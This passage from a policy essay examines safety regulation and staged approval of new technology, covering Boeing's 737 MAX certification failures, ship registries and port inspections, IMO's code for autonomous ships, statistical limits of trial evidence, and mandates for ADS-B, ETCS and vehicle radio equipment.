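Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists their five themes: pressure to keep up production, faulty assumptions, concealment, the divided loyalties of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the main facts about MCAS also appear in other inquiries.

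Better information would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Even then, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

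### What to delegate

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act limited manufacturers' power to certify their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf. These measures addressed what went wrong with MCAS but did less about factory faults, such as the missing bolts behind the Alaska Airlines blowout.

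The Act did not end delegation, and ending it would probably be a mistake. A new airliner involves hundreds of specialist fields, some of which a regulator might need for only a few weeks in a decade. The manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. If the agency did every routine check itself, its few software experts would have less time for the novel parts, and safer new aircraft would enter service later.

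ICAO lets a country delegate work but holds the country responsible for the result, and says the country still needs enough staff to deal with whoever does the work. Those staff have to choose carefully what to check. Suppose a company's employees approve 1,000 items on the regulator's behalf, three of them wrongly. If the regulator rechecks 50 at random, it has only about a 14 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. Rechecking every item that involves new software able to move the controls, which would have included MCAS, would work much better.

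Delegated powers should also be easy to take back. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX and had its own inspectors do it instead. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's work with its own before returning more of the job.

### When the owner can choose the regulator

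Shipowners can often choose their main regulator, which Boeing could not do for an aircraft it designed in the United States. A ship's main regulator is the country that registers it, known as the flag state, and many registries accept foreign owners and compete for their fees. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. An owner who dislikes one registry's demands can move to another, so a registry that refuses approval risks losing the owner's fees.

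Few flag states have the staff to inspect their ships worldwide, so they delegate most technical work to classification societies. The shipowner pays the society and can usually replace it, which creates a conflict of interest similar to Boeing's. Courts can sometimes hold a society to account. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the oil company Total and RINA, the Italian society that had certified the ship.

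Ports provide a check on weak registries, because they can inspect and detain a foreign ship. European and Canadian port authorities, which cooperate under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, have long ranked registries by how often their ships fail. The traditional method treats 7 per cent of inspections ending in detention as normal and allows for chance. For *N* inspections over three years, the limits are:

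0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

A registry with 1,000 inspections therefore goes on the black list if it has 84 or more detentions and on the white list if it has 56 or fewer. Ships from white-listed registries generally face fewer inspections, so registries can also compete by being strict. Several of the largest open registries have good records, and the worst problems tend to involve small or fraudulent ones.

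Aviation authorities can put pressure on another country's regulator more directly. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* describes two ratings for foreign regulators, based on whether they oversee airlines to ICAO standards. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA downgraded Malaysia's regulator in 2019, Malaysian airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones. This gave the airlines a commercial reason to want a stricter regulator at home.

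Autonomous ships will make port inspections less effective. An inspector can see a corroded lifeboat, but not that last month's software update made the ship worse at recognising fishing boats. Small registries could share the experts they need. If eight countries each need a specialist in machine perception for 25 days a year, together they need one full-time engineer. They would still have to agree whose law applies and who signs a refusal.

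Without waiting for that agreement, port countries could require any autonomous ship to carry a summary of its safety evidence, the software version the flag state approved, and the name of the engineer who reviewed it. If the registry could not supply these, the port could refuse entry or require a crew on board.

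## Permitting more autonomy in stages

A regulator may require a crew on board as a first stage of autonomy, so that a ship can start work while people are there to take over, and remove the requirement later. It can also start with the easiest routes, weather and cargo, and relax each limit as the evidence improves. It should decide beforehand what would justify relaxing each limit and what would justify restoring it.

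The MASS Code is the most complete written procedure for permitting more autonomy in stages. IMO adopted it in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. It covers cargo ships on which software or remote operators do work a crew would normally do, and the shore centres that control those ships. Its standard is the level of safety people expect of a conventional ship. The code gives autonomous ships no privileges over other ships, whereas the American drone proposal would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft.

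The code requires operators on board or ashore to be ready at all times to take over from the software. The industry also seems to be moving towards human supervision. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that stands to certify such ships.

### From the first document to the full certificate

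A company that wants approval works through five steps with the flag state. The steps can overlap, and the flag state can ask for more documents or accept a different procedure.

| Step | What the company submits | What the flag state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations, first design documents, broad risk assessment | What the company will have to prove |
| Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and machines, list of rules the ship departs from, test plan | Whether the design and test plan are good enough |
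| Testing | Results from simulations, individual systems and the whole ship | Whether the ship may start work on a provisional certificate |
| Final approval | Final design, test reports, argument that the ship is as safe as a conventional one | Whether to issue a full certificate |
| Operation | Updated documents after a change | Whether the change needs new tests |

Suppose a company wants to run a container ship with nobody on board between two ports 60 nautical miles apart. Its **concept of operations** describes the ship, the route and who or what does each task. Remote operators might steer in both harbours, and software might steer in open water under the supervision of an operator ashore. Every later assessment starts from this document, so the company has to revisit it whenever the hardware, software, operations or management change.

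The **operational envelope** sets out what the ship can do and under what conditions. It might allow winds up to 15 metres per second, visibility of at least 2 nautical miles and no more than ten other ships within 6 nautical miles. Each automated system also has its own limits and should be able to detect when it is outside them. The code distinguishes a fault the ship can tolerate from one that takes it outside the envelope.

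| What happens | Status under the code | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One of two radars fails, but the other covers the same area | Degraded, but still within the envelope | Ship continues and alerts the operator |
| Fog cuts visibility to half a nautical mile | Outside the envelope | Ship enters a **fallback state**, such as anchoring in a chosen area |
| The anchor drags | Beyond the fallback state | Operator starts a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |

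The company has to define each fallback state in advance, be able to test it, and check that it works everywhere on the route. Suppose a ship's engine fails in water too deep for anchoring, and the wind pushes it towards a reef at 2 knots. If the nearest tug is two hours away, the ship needs to be more than 4 nautical miles from the reef when the engine stops. The company can move the route further from the reef or pay for a closer tug, but it has to write either choice into the envelope before the ship sails.

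The risk assessment begins as a broad search for dangerous functions and becomes more detailed as the design settles. It must cover single failures and events that could affect several systems at once, such as a cyberattack on a company that provides both of the ship's satellite links. The code calls for independent layers of protection, and more of them where the risk is higher.

Engineers then use the assessment to plan the tests. They have to try wrong inputs, unexpected timing, equipment faults and every fallback state without creating new hazards.

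A ship cannot sail without a certificate, but the company cannot finish testing it until it sails. The code therefore allows the flag state to issue a **provisional certificate** after the company has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the ship to a stated area and period. The ship also needs extra protection during the tests, which in this example could mean keeping a crew on board.

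According to IMO's report of the session, some delegations were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. Under the final text, the flag state issues them. This could cause trouble when a lenient registry approves tests in another country's waters. One delegation restated its right to regulate autonomous ships entering its own waters.

The full-scale test comes next, and simulation may not replace it. Remote operators must take part in realistic scenarios before certification. For final approval, the company links each test result to the plan, explains why the ship is as safe as a conventional one, and lists any remaining restrictions.

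Like other goal-based rules, the code lets the regulator decide how much testing is enough. It sets no minimum number of voyages and no pass mark, so one flag state could accept ten trial voyages while another requires a thousand.

### What the certificates cover

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it controls. A company with six ships and two centres, either of which can control any ship, needs six ship certificates and 12 centre certificates. This requires a lot of paperwork, but it means someone has to check each combination of ship and centre. If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state has to review that ship's own certificate and the centre's other certificates.

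A ship's certificate lapses if the ship misses a survey or moves to another flag. The new flag state must be satisfied that the ship complies before issuing another certificate, which makes it harder for an owner to escape a strict registry by switching. A ship also needs an extra survey for major changes, including software updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. The code sets no measurable threshold for a major update, so flag states should ask companies to report every software update.

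Ships have to store operating data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and hand it to the flag state or investigators on request. Remote centres need tamper-proof storage. Thirty days may be too short when nobody notices an accident. A large ship could hit a small fishing boat without detecting it, finish its voyage and overwrite the data before investigators identified the ship. Flag states could require companies to keep the smaller records, such as positions, detections and commands, for a year.

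The radio link between ship and centre must keep its full capacity after any single failure. The company also has to rank its data so that, when capacity falls, the link drops video and still carries commands and alarms. If the link becomes too poor for safe operation, the ship enters a fallback state.

Approving ships one at a time can miss a weakness they share, because a satellite service that works for one ship may not be able to carry video from 40 in the same strait. Some delegations told IMO's committee that the code pays too little attention to how networks are governed. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and oversight like the one for the maritime distress system.

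### Who is in command

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master can work ashore if no one is on board, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before accepting command, although the code doesn't specify how long.

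The navigation system cannot use a new or changed voyage plan until the master has approved it. The master must also have an override that is simple, acts immediately and is independent of the system it controls. Only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore must show which. These rules make it much easier to establish responsibility after an accident, but they can't help a master whose radio link has failed, so the fallback state has to cover that case.

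One master or operator may be able to supervise several ships. The code sets no maximum and leaves the number to staffing plans that flag states approve. Suppose an operator supervises five ships, and each needs help twice a day for half an hour. While the operator is helping one ship, there is about a 15 per cent chance that another will need help too. With ten such half-hours a day, requests would overlap more than once a day on average. A centre therefore needs spare operators, and adding a ship can make the ships it already supervises less safe. The code lists adding a second ship to a centre as an example of a change that may require a fresh review.

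### What Japan's trials showed

Japan had tested many of these functions before the code existed. In early 2022 the Nippon Foundation's MEGURI 2040 project ran trials on working ships with crews on board. The table shows three of the longest.

| Ship | Trial | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| *Soleil*, a 222-metre car ferry | 240 kilometres in about 7 hours, at up to 26 knots | Navigation, collision avoidance, turning and reversing in port |
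| *Sunflower Shiretoko*, a car ferry | 750 kilometres in about 18 hours | Navigation and collision avoidance |
| *Suzaku*, a 95-metre container ship | 790 kilometres in about 40 hours, including busy Tokyo Bay | Navigation and collision avoidance, with monitoring and emergency control from shore |

Orca AI, which supplied lookout equipment for the *Suzaku*, reported that the ship sailed without human intervention for about 99 per cent of the voyage and made 107 avoidance manoeuvres. That is impressive in crowded water, but the remaining 1 per cent of the 40-hour voyage is about 24 minutes, which is long enough for a collision. A regulator would learn more from a description of those 24 minutes than from the percentage, because a person may have taken over for convenience or to prevent an accident.

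Stage 2 of the project tests whether the equipment can support commercial service. It uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to the IMO. One of the vessels, the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, began commercial service with autonomous navigation in December 2025, with its crew still on board. The MASS Code does not cover passenger ships, so Japan has had to rely on its own approval process. The project has moved from single demonstrations to routine voyages, which give a much better measure of how often people have to step in.

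### How many safe hours are enough

The three trials in the table lasted about 65 hours in total. To see how little that proves about serious accidents, assume that they happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of having none in *T* hours is then:

*e*^(−*λT*)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, the trial has to be long enough that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without an accident. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

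*T* = ln 20 ÷ *λ* ≈ 3 ÷ *λ*

For a rate of one serious accident per million hours, *T*, the operating time needed without a serious accident, is about 3 million hours. A busy ship operates for perhaps 8,000 hours a year, so ten ships would need 37 years to reach that total. If a serious accident does happen, they would need longer.

| Serious accidents during the trial | Hours needed | Time for 10 ships | Time for 100 ships |
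|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 37 years | 3.7 years |
| One | 4.7 million | 59 years | 5.9 years |
| Two | 6.3 million | 79 years | 7.9 years |

By the same formula, 65 hours without an accident rule out only rates above about one in 22 hours.

The test can also fail fleets that meet the limit. A fleet whose true accident rate was half the limit would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without an accident. Software updates make it even harder to show that a fleet meets the limit. If ten ships receive a major update every six months, each version runs for only 40,000 hours, which is enough to rule out accident rates above about one in 13,000 hours. Whether hours on the old version still count depends on what the engineers changed.

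Requiring this proof before the first crewless voyage would in effect ban crewless ships, even if they were safer than crewed ones. But a regulator that ignored the calculation could mistake a few years without accidents for proof of safety. Permitting autonomy in stages lets the regulator proceed without the proof while limiting the damage from an accident that nobody could rule out, for example by keeping early ships away from ferries and dangerous cargo. The regulator still needs safety evidence that builds up faster than an accident record does.

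### What simulation and near misses can add

Engineers can simulate more encounters overnight than a ship meets in its lifetime. If software handles 300,000 simulated crossings without a collision, its true collision rate in that simulation is probably below one in 100,000. But that estimate doesn't account for situations the simulation leaves out. Suppose 1 per cent of real encounters involve wooden boats that barely show on radar, the simulation has none, and the software hits one in 1,000 of them. Those boats would add another collision per 100,000 encounters, doubling the engineers' estimated maximum.

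Simulation is best for finding failures and testing variations of a known danger. Engineers can replay a real close call with thicker fog, a later turn or a failed radar. They should also use the simulator to predict the results of sea trials before running them. If the simulated ship stops in 400 metres and the real one takes 600, the regulator has good reason to trust the simulated collision rate less.

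Near misses are frequent enough to compare statistically. Suppose each crewed ship on a route passes dangerously close to another vessel once every 1,000 hours. Ten such ships, each sailing about 8,000 hours a year, would have about 80 close passes. If ten autonomous ships had 56 in the same number of hours, a difference at least that large would have only about a 4 per cent probability of arising by chance. One year of near-miss data could therefore show an improvement that would take decades to appear in the accident record.

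However, fewer near misses may not mean fewer collisions. Software might keep well clear of every ship it detects but hit the few it fails to detect, and its near-miss count could stay low until the first collision. The ship's own log would omit the undetected boats, so shore radar or another independent source should supply the count. Regulators should also examine how each near miss happened, because one undetected boat can be more worrying than ten close passes that the software tracked throughout.

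Companies can collect some of this evidence before the software controls anything. While a crew steers, the software can run in the background and record what it would have done. Engineers then examine where its choices differed from the crew's. This first stage costs little, but it can't show how other ships would have reacted to the software's manoeuvres.

### Learning from a voluntary code

IMO (2026) explains that the code is voluntary at first so that governments can test it before it becomes binding. Existing shipping rules assume a crew on board, and few countries have experience of approving anything else. If the code had been mandatory from the start, its untested parts would have been much harder to correct. Countries have a strong reason to pool their results, because a hundred ships provide evidence ten times as fast as ten.

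IMO's committee has agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the code works in practice. Its working group ran out of time to draft the details in May. It left these tasks for the next session:

- a framework for the phase
- a reporting template with agreed data fields and formats
- specifications for a shared data repository
- requests to IMO's specialist bodies to review parts of the code

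IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) sets that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the committee has not yet decided any of them. Flag states have been able to use the code since July, but they have had no common way to report what they learn.

Delegations broadly wanted structured, evidence-based reporting, but some warned against making it burdensome, especially for developing countries. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea called for standard data collection and strict deadlines. As with drone waivers, regulators can calculate failure rates only if operators report their hours, and here they need the hours for each mode of operation. The template should also record the software version and every override, lost link, close pass and departure from the envelope, because a repository of successes alone would be of little use to the people drafting the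 mandatory code.

They are due to start that work in 2028. IMO aims to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, accepting that it might have to revisit the 2030 target.

The delegations who prefer 2036 have a good case if few ships take part. Thirty ships reporting for the three years from 2027 to 2029 would provide 720,000 hours. Even with no serious accident, the true rate could be as high as one in 240,000 hours. Four more years would bring the total to 1.68 million hours and lower that upper limit to about one in 560,000, still well short of the one-in-a-million standard. Delay would also leave ships under a voluntary code for longer. A sensible compromise would be to make the well-understood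 parts, such as data logging and the override, mandatory on time and leave the least-tested parts voluntary until there is more evidence.

### Why Europe kept two pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered the next stage of autonomy for airliners but did not permit it. Airliners normally fly with at least two pilots. Manufacturers had proposed letting one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone, and a more distant idea was to have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The researchers analysed the hazards, looked for ways to offset them, and used simulator experiments to examine how pilots cope alone.

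The study, published in 2025, concluded that with present cockpits nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as flying with two. The problems included a pilot falling ill or asleep, mistakes that a colleague would have caught, the grogginess of a resting pilot who has to take over suddenly, and the difficulty of taking toilet breaks. EASA did not go ahead with rules to permit the change and turned to cockpit technology that could first help two-pilot crews.

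The researchers found that supporters of the change could not show it would be equally safe, though the research did not prove that it would cause more accidents. The burden of proof was on the supporters. Requiring them to show equal safety is demanding, but the existing arrangement is already very safe, so passengers would have had little to gain from taking the risk.

The study also shows that an intermediate stage of automation can be more dangerous than either the crewed operation before it or the fully automated one after it. Removing one pilot leaves nobody to check the other's work, while the equipment still depends on that person being healthy and alert. The same could happen in a remote operations centre with one person on duty at night. A ship's owner can fix that more cheaply than an airline can, by putting a second person on duty.

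### When to advance, pause or go back

The MASS Code already requires new surveys or assessments after major changes and serious failures, but it gives less guidance on an unchanged ship that performs worse than expected. Flag states can fill that gap because the code lets them attach conditions to a ship's operation. They should write limits into those conditions before each stage begins, when neither they nor the operator know which limits will be inconvenient.

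The table gives possible criteria for ten container ships to meet before the company removes their small crews. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that crewed ships on the same route would have about 20 close passes a quarter.

| Evidence | Advance | Pause | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close passes, counted by shore radar | Clearly fewer than crewed ships over a year | 30 or more in a quarter | Software repeatedly fails to detect the same kind of vessel |
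| Fallback states | Every one works in unannounced tests | One fails in a test | One fails when the ship needs it |
| Overrides | None needed to prevent an accident for a year | One probably prevented an accident | An operator could not override in time |
| Records | Outsiders can reconstruct every trip they sample | Data are missing | The company altered or withheld data |
| Software | No major change for six months | A major update awaits its survey | An update caused a dangerous failure |

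A ship should meet every condition in the "advance" column before it moves to the next stage, while a single entry in either of the other columns is enough to act on. The requirement for advancing is stricter because advancing too soon could kill someone, whereas an unnecessary pause delays some cargo.

The limits still have to allow for chance. A fleet exactly as safe as the crewed ships would have more than 20 close passes in about 44 per cent of quarters, so a limit of 20 would often stop it. It would reach 30 only about once in 11 years. Pauses also have to be short when a company reports a problem promptly, or companies will learn not to report problems. A few days may be enough to check the logs and decide whether the whole fleet shares the fault.

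A shipping company can go back to crewed voyages only if its ships still have a bridge and somewhere for a crew to sleep, and if it can call on qualified people at short notice. Owners will want to give all of this up, because much of the saving from a crewless ship comes from not having it. The regulator should therefore treat removing the bridge as a separate stage, and require far more evidence for it than for the first voyage without a crew.

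## Deciding who pays, when to mandate and what not to build

A shipowner can pay to keep or remove the bridge on its own ship, but cannot make nearby fishing boats carry transmitters. Transmitters are most useful once other vessels have them too, so each boat owner has a reason to let the others buy first. Governments can solve this by paying for the equipment or requiring it, but they can also commit a whole industry to the wrong equipment.

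### What partial fitting achieves

Suppose two vehicles can coordinate an avoidance manoeuvre only if both carry the same unit. If a share *p* of vehicles carry it and vehicles meet at random, both have it in *p*² of encounters. Fitting half the vehicles covers only 25 per cent of encounters, and fitting 90 per cent covers 81 per cent.

Equipment that reports to the ground avoids this problem. Each new transmitter adds one vehicle to a controller's display, whatever other owners do, so coverage grows in proportion to *p*. The benefits of receivers grow even faster if every vehicle already transmits, because a crew with a receiver can then avoid the other vehicle without its help. At least one of the two vehicles has a receiver in 1 − (1 − *p*)² of encounters.

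| Share of vehicles fitted | Both must carry the unit | Unit reports to the ground | One receiver is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 99% |

A planner should therefore get transmitters fitted before receivers. Once everyone transmits, even the first owner to buy a receiver gets the full benefit immediately.

Concentrating the equipment also helps when a unit works only if both boats in an encounter carry one. Suppose two ports each have 500 local boats that never visit the other port. Equipping half the boats in each port covers about 25 per cent of all encounters. Equipping every boat in one port and none in the other costs the same and covers 50 per cent.

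The deadlock can end once enough vehicles are fitted. Suppose 1,000 owners have one vehicle each. A unit costs €20,000 and would save its owner €50,000 over its life if everyone else had one. If the saving grows in proportion to the number of units in use, it covers the cost only once 40 per cent of vehicles are fitted. Below that level, an owner who considers only the present situation will wait, even though every owner would be €30,000 better off if they all bought together. A government could pay the full cost for the first 400 owners, a total of €8 million, and the other 600 would then have reason to buy without help. In practice, some owners would never save enough to cover the cost, and they will need a permanent subsidy, a legal requirement or an exemption.

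### Four ways to get equipment fitted

| Method | Who pays | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Taxpayers, or the users who benefit | A few early buyers would persuade the rest | Owners may wait for a better offer |
| Equipment mandate | Vehicle owners | Nearly every vehicle must have the equipment | Deadlines slip if products are not ready |
| Priority service | Vehicle owners, who get something in return | Berths, runways or routes are scarce | Offers little to people who avoid busy places |
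| Public ownership | Taxpayers, or users through fees | Many operators share one system | The public pays running costs and any loss |

A subsidy has to be large enough to matter and last long enough for recipients to use it. In 2016 the FAA offered owners of small aircraft 20,000 rebates of $500 for fitting ADS-B Out, and they claimed only about half in the first year. The EU spent far more on ETCS, but the money covered less than 5 per cent of the estimated cost on the main rail corridors. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) also reports that half the grants awarded under one programme between 2007 and 2013 were withdrawn, mainly because testing, approval and changes to specifications took longer than the grants allowed.

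Priority service costs the public less. Before its mandate took effect, the FAA made agreements with airlines that could include preferred routes and shared avionics costs. A port could offer earlier berths to ships that send authenticated positions. But priority gives a private pilot flying from a quiet airfield no reason to buy the equipment.

Public ownership suits shared ground systems, though a government can also pay a company to run them. The FAA hired ITT in 2007 to build and own the ADS-B ground stations, and it buys the stations' data. The National Academies point out that digital infrastructure needs money for operation and maintenance as well as construction. A planner who budgets only for construction may end up with a network that nobody can afford to run.

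Coordination is much easier when a single owner has both the vehicles and the infrastructure. The European Court of Auditors found that ETCS was easier to install outside the EU, where one railway company in one country was typically equipping new lines with no older signals to replace.

### The American ADS-B mandate

In May 2010 the FAA gave aircraft owners until 1 January 2020 to fit ADS-B Out to keep flying in the busiest and highest airspace. *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010) gives two reasons for the long notice. Most airlines could do the work during scheduled maintenance, and the ground stations, due in 2013, would have been running for about seven years by the deadline.

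The FAA estimated the total cost through 2035 at $3.3 billion to $7.0 billion, most of it for aircraft owners, and the benefits at $6.8 billion to $8.5 billion. The estimated benefits were savings in fuel and time, lower carbon emissions and room for more flights. They did not include prevented accidents.

Much of the cost would come before the benefits, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which reduces the value of money the later it arrives. At 7 per cent a year, $1 million in 2035 was worth about $172,000 in 2009. The table combines the FAA's lowest cost estimate with its highest benefit estimate, and then the reverse.

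| Discount rate | Best case, net benefit | Worst case, net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$5.2 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 3% | +$2.3 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 7% | +$0.6 billion | −$2.0 billion |

The FAA concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but that conclusion depended on avionics turning out to be cheap. Keeping radar would have been cheapest, but the FAA rejected it because it expected that radar could not support future traffic growth.

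The people who paid were often not the ones who gained. The FAA had estimated that private and other general aviation owners would pay $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion and might receive up to $200 million in benefits. AOPA, the pilots' association, pointed out in *ADS-B* that on those figures the owners' costs would be 6 to 22 times their benefits. It also complained that nobody could yet buy a unit that met the rule.

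The FAA considered three remedies: making the equipment cheaper, adding services for small aircraft, or applying the rule to less airspace. It dropped a requirement for a second antenna and promised to explore new services, but it did not reduce the airspace covered because exempting small aircraft would have reduced the benefits for everyone else. That was a reasonable argument for requiring the equipment, but a weak one for making owners of small aircraft pay the full cost of theirs. Airlines would have received much of the savings in fuel and time, so a charge on their flights could have paid for some of the small aircraft's transmitters.

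Some early buyers lost out too. About 7,500 American aircraft were already sending some ADS-B data, but only about 1,500 sent enough to be useful to controllers. The older units did not properly report how reliable their position data was, so the FAA would not let controllers use it to keep aircraft apart. The agency estimated that an upgrade would cost about $15,000 per aircraft, and even then the aircraft would not meet all of the new rule's requirements. The FAA's decision was sound on safety grounds, but owners learned from it to wait for the final standard before buying.

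The FAA also made ADS-B receivers useful to early buyers years before the deadline. Its ground stations took the radar positions of aircraft that did not yet have ADS-B transmitters and broadcast them to aircraft with receivers. The service worked only where there was radar and a ground station, and pilots could use it only as advice.

The FAA kept its 2020 deadline, although it gave some operators until the end of 2024 to replace older GPS receivers. Congress, by contrast, had postponed the deadline for positive train control. Keeping a deadline rewards the owners who met it, but it is fair only if the products, approvals and workshops are ready in time.

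### Adding receivers 21 years later

The FAA left ADS-B In, the receiving half, out of the 2010 rule because its standards were immature and nobody had shown the benefits of fitting it everywhere. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes that accident investigators had been recommending it since 2008. The FAA had good reason to leave it out in 2010, when few aircraft transmitted. By 2020 nearly every aircraft in the affected airspace did, so each new receiver would have been useful immediately. A regulator that postpones part of a system should set a date for reconsidering it, or the postponement can last until an accident.

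According to Walsh, the December 2026 deal in Congress would require receivers by the end of 2031 and would also require larger aircraft to carry systems integrated into the cockpit. AOPA reported that an earlier version of the bill required the FAA to determine whether portable receivers could be enough for aircraft up to 12,500 pounds. Allowing portable receivers would cut the cost considerably for owners of small aircraft.

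Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the cost for existing commercial and military aircraft would be minimal. But the head of the manufacturers' association told senators in June that progress also depended on FAA certification staff, common international standards, parts and workshop capacity (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate*).

Suppose 100,000 aircraft need the work and workshops can fit 25,000 a year. Five years is enough if owners come forward steadily. If the owners of 60,000 aircraft wait until the final year, the workshops will need about two years and five months to fit them all. The FAA could avoid that queue by giving different groups of aircraft different deadlines.

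### Why ETCS spread slowly

ETCS needs equipment on both trains and track, and different organisations usually pay for each. The EU first made it a legal obligation in 1996, but the European Commission did not start assessing the cost until 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors. By the end of 2016 the system was working on 4,121 (8 per cent) of the 51,000 kilometres of main corridors due to have it by 2030. About 10 per cent of the EU's trains carried it.

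If those trains had run at random across the corridors, less than 1 per cent of all corridor traffic would have had ETCS on both train and track. In practice, most of the equipped trains were high-speed ones, which often ran on equipped lines. But Poland had bought trains with ETCS when only 218 of its 3,763 kilometres of corridor were equipped, so the trains ran with it switched off on the rest.

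Equipping both the track and the trains was expensive. The auditors extrapolated from Danish and Dutch budgets to estimate a cost of about €1.44 million per kilometre of line. This included related work such as new interlocking, some of which ageing railways would have needed anyway. The Commission's figure of €100,000 to €350,000 per kilometre covered only the equipment and its installation. Fitting an existing locomotive typically cost €375,000 to €550,000, while the benefits went largely to the rail sector and society as a whole.

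The specification also changed about every two years, which made this worse. Trains with the second main version could not run on track built for the third. One group of German freight locomotives cost €420,000 to €630,000 each to fit, and upgrading them to the third version would add about €270,000. Spain still had to upgrade 55 per cent of its ETCS lines and 158 of its 362 equipped vehicles. No train in the EU had a unit that worked on every ETCS line.

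When a country chose to switch depended mostly on the age of its old signals. Denmark decided to replace its national system outright because it expected the old equipment to last only until 2020, though installation has since slipped by about a decade. Germany already had two systems that worked well, so it planned to equip only 60 per cent of its corridor lines with the new system by 2030. Waiting made sense for the German track manager, but it left international freight operators paying for several systems on the same locomotive.

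The Commission did not take legal action against countries that missed their targets, and in 2017 it replaced the targets with later ones. It also set no date for switching off the national systems, so train operators did not know how long they would have to carry and maintain the old equipment alongside the new.

More recent evidence from Austria suggests that the version problem has persisted. The Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of Austria's part of the core European network had the equipment by the end of 2024, but only 12 per cent of the national railway's whole network did. Some trains that already had ETCS needed another refit to match the track. Five finished installations stood unused because of legal uncertainty about their approval. By 2035, the railway also has to replace the radio system that carries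 ETCS data.

ETCS is easier to justify where it solves a local problem. On Vienna's busiest suburban line, it should help cut the interval between trains from about 3 minutes to 2.5, which would raise the maximum from 20 trains an hour to 24. The operator would benefit even if no other line had ETCS.

### Radio spectrum that few cars used

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio spectrum, reserved 75 megahertz for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. Planners assumed that cars would use a standard called DSRC to warn each other of sudden braking, hidden junctions and unsafe lane changes. Two decades later, the FCC's *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020) reported that the system had "barely been deployed". The document was a draft of the order that took most of the spectrum back.

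Partial fitting explains much of the failure, because the equipment helps only when both cars in an encounter have it. American drivers replace about 6 per cent of their cars each year, so even a mandate covering every new car would have equipped about 30 per cent of cars after five years and covered 9 per cent of encounters. After ten years it would have covered 36 per cent of encounters. The road safety regulator did not propose such a mandate until 2017, and later withdrew it.

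Meanwhile, carmakers found equipment that helped the first buyer even if no other car had it. The FCC (2024) notes that radar, laser scanners and cameras now provide many of the warnings that planners had expected to come by radio. A car with automatic emergency braking can stop for an old car that transmits nothing. The National Academies report that automated cars with detailed maps depend much less on the quality of road infrastructure than those without.

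On 18 November 2020 the FCC voted to open the lower 45 megahertz to uses such as Wi-Fi. It kept 30 megahertz for vehicles but chose a newer standard, C-V2X, which cannot communicate with DSRC. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

The transport department had committed about $45 million to three large pilot projects alone, and states and suppliers spent more. The larger loss may have been the 21 years in which others could have used the spectrum. By 2024, the FCC was setting a timetable for ending DSRC and considering who should reimburse those who had installed it (*Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band*, 2024). It would have been fairer to decide who would reimburse them before they bought the equipment.

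The slow start was foreseeable in 1999, because anyone could have calculated how little the first buyers would gain. The success of cheap cameras and radar was harder to predict. Supporters of vehicle messages can still argue that cameras cannot see around corners and that the technology never had a fair trial because it was never mandated. Those arguments justify keeping some spectrum for vehicle messages, but not reserving all 75 megahertz for two decades without a review.

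### A landing system overtaken by satellites

In 1978 ICAO chose the Microwave Landing System (MLS) to replace the Instrument Landing System, whose radio beams guide aircraft down a single straight path. Microwave beams would cover a wider area, allow curved approaches and be less sensitive to nearby buildings. Planners assumed airports would need these advantages as traffic grew, and expected international airports to switch by 1998.

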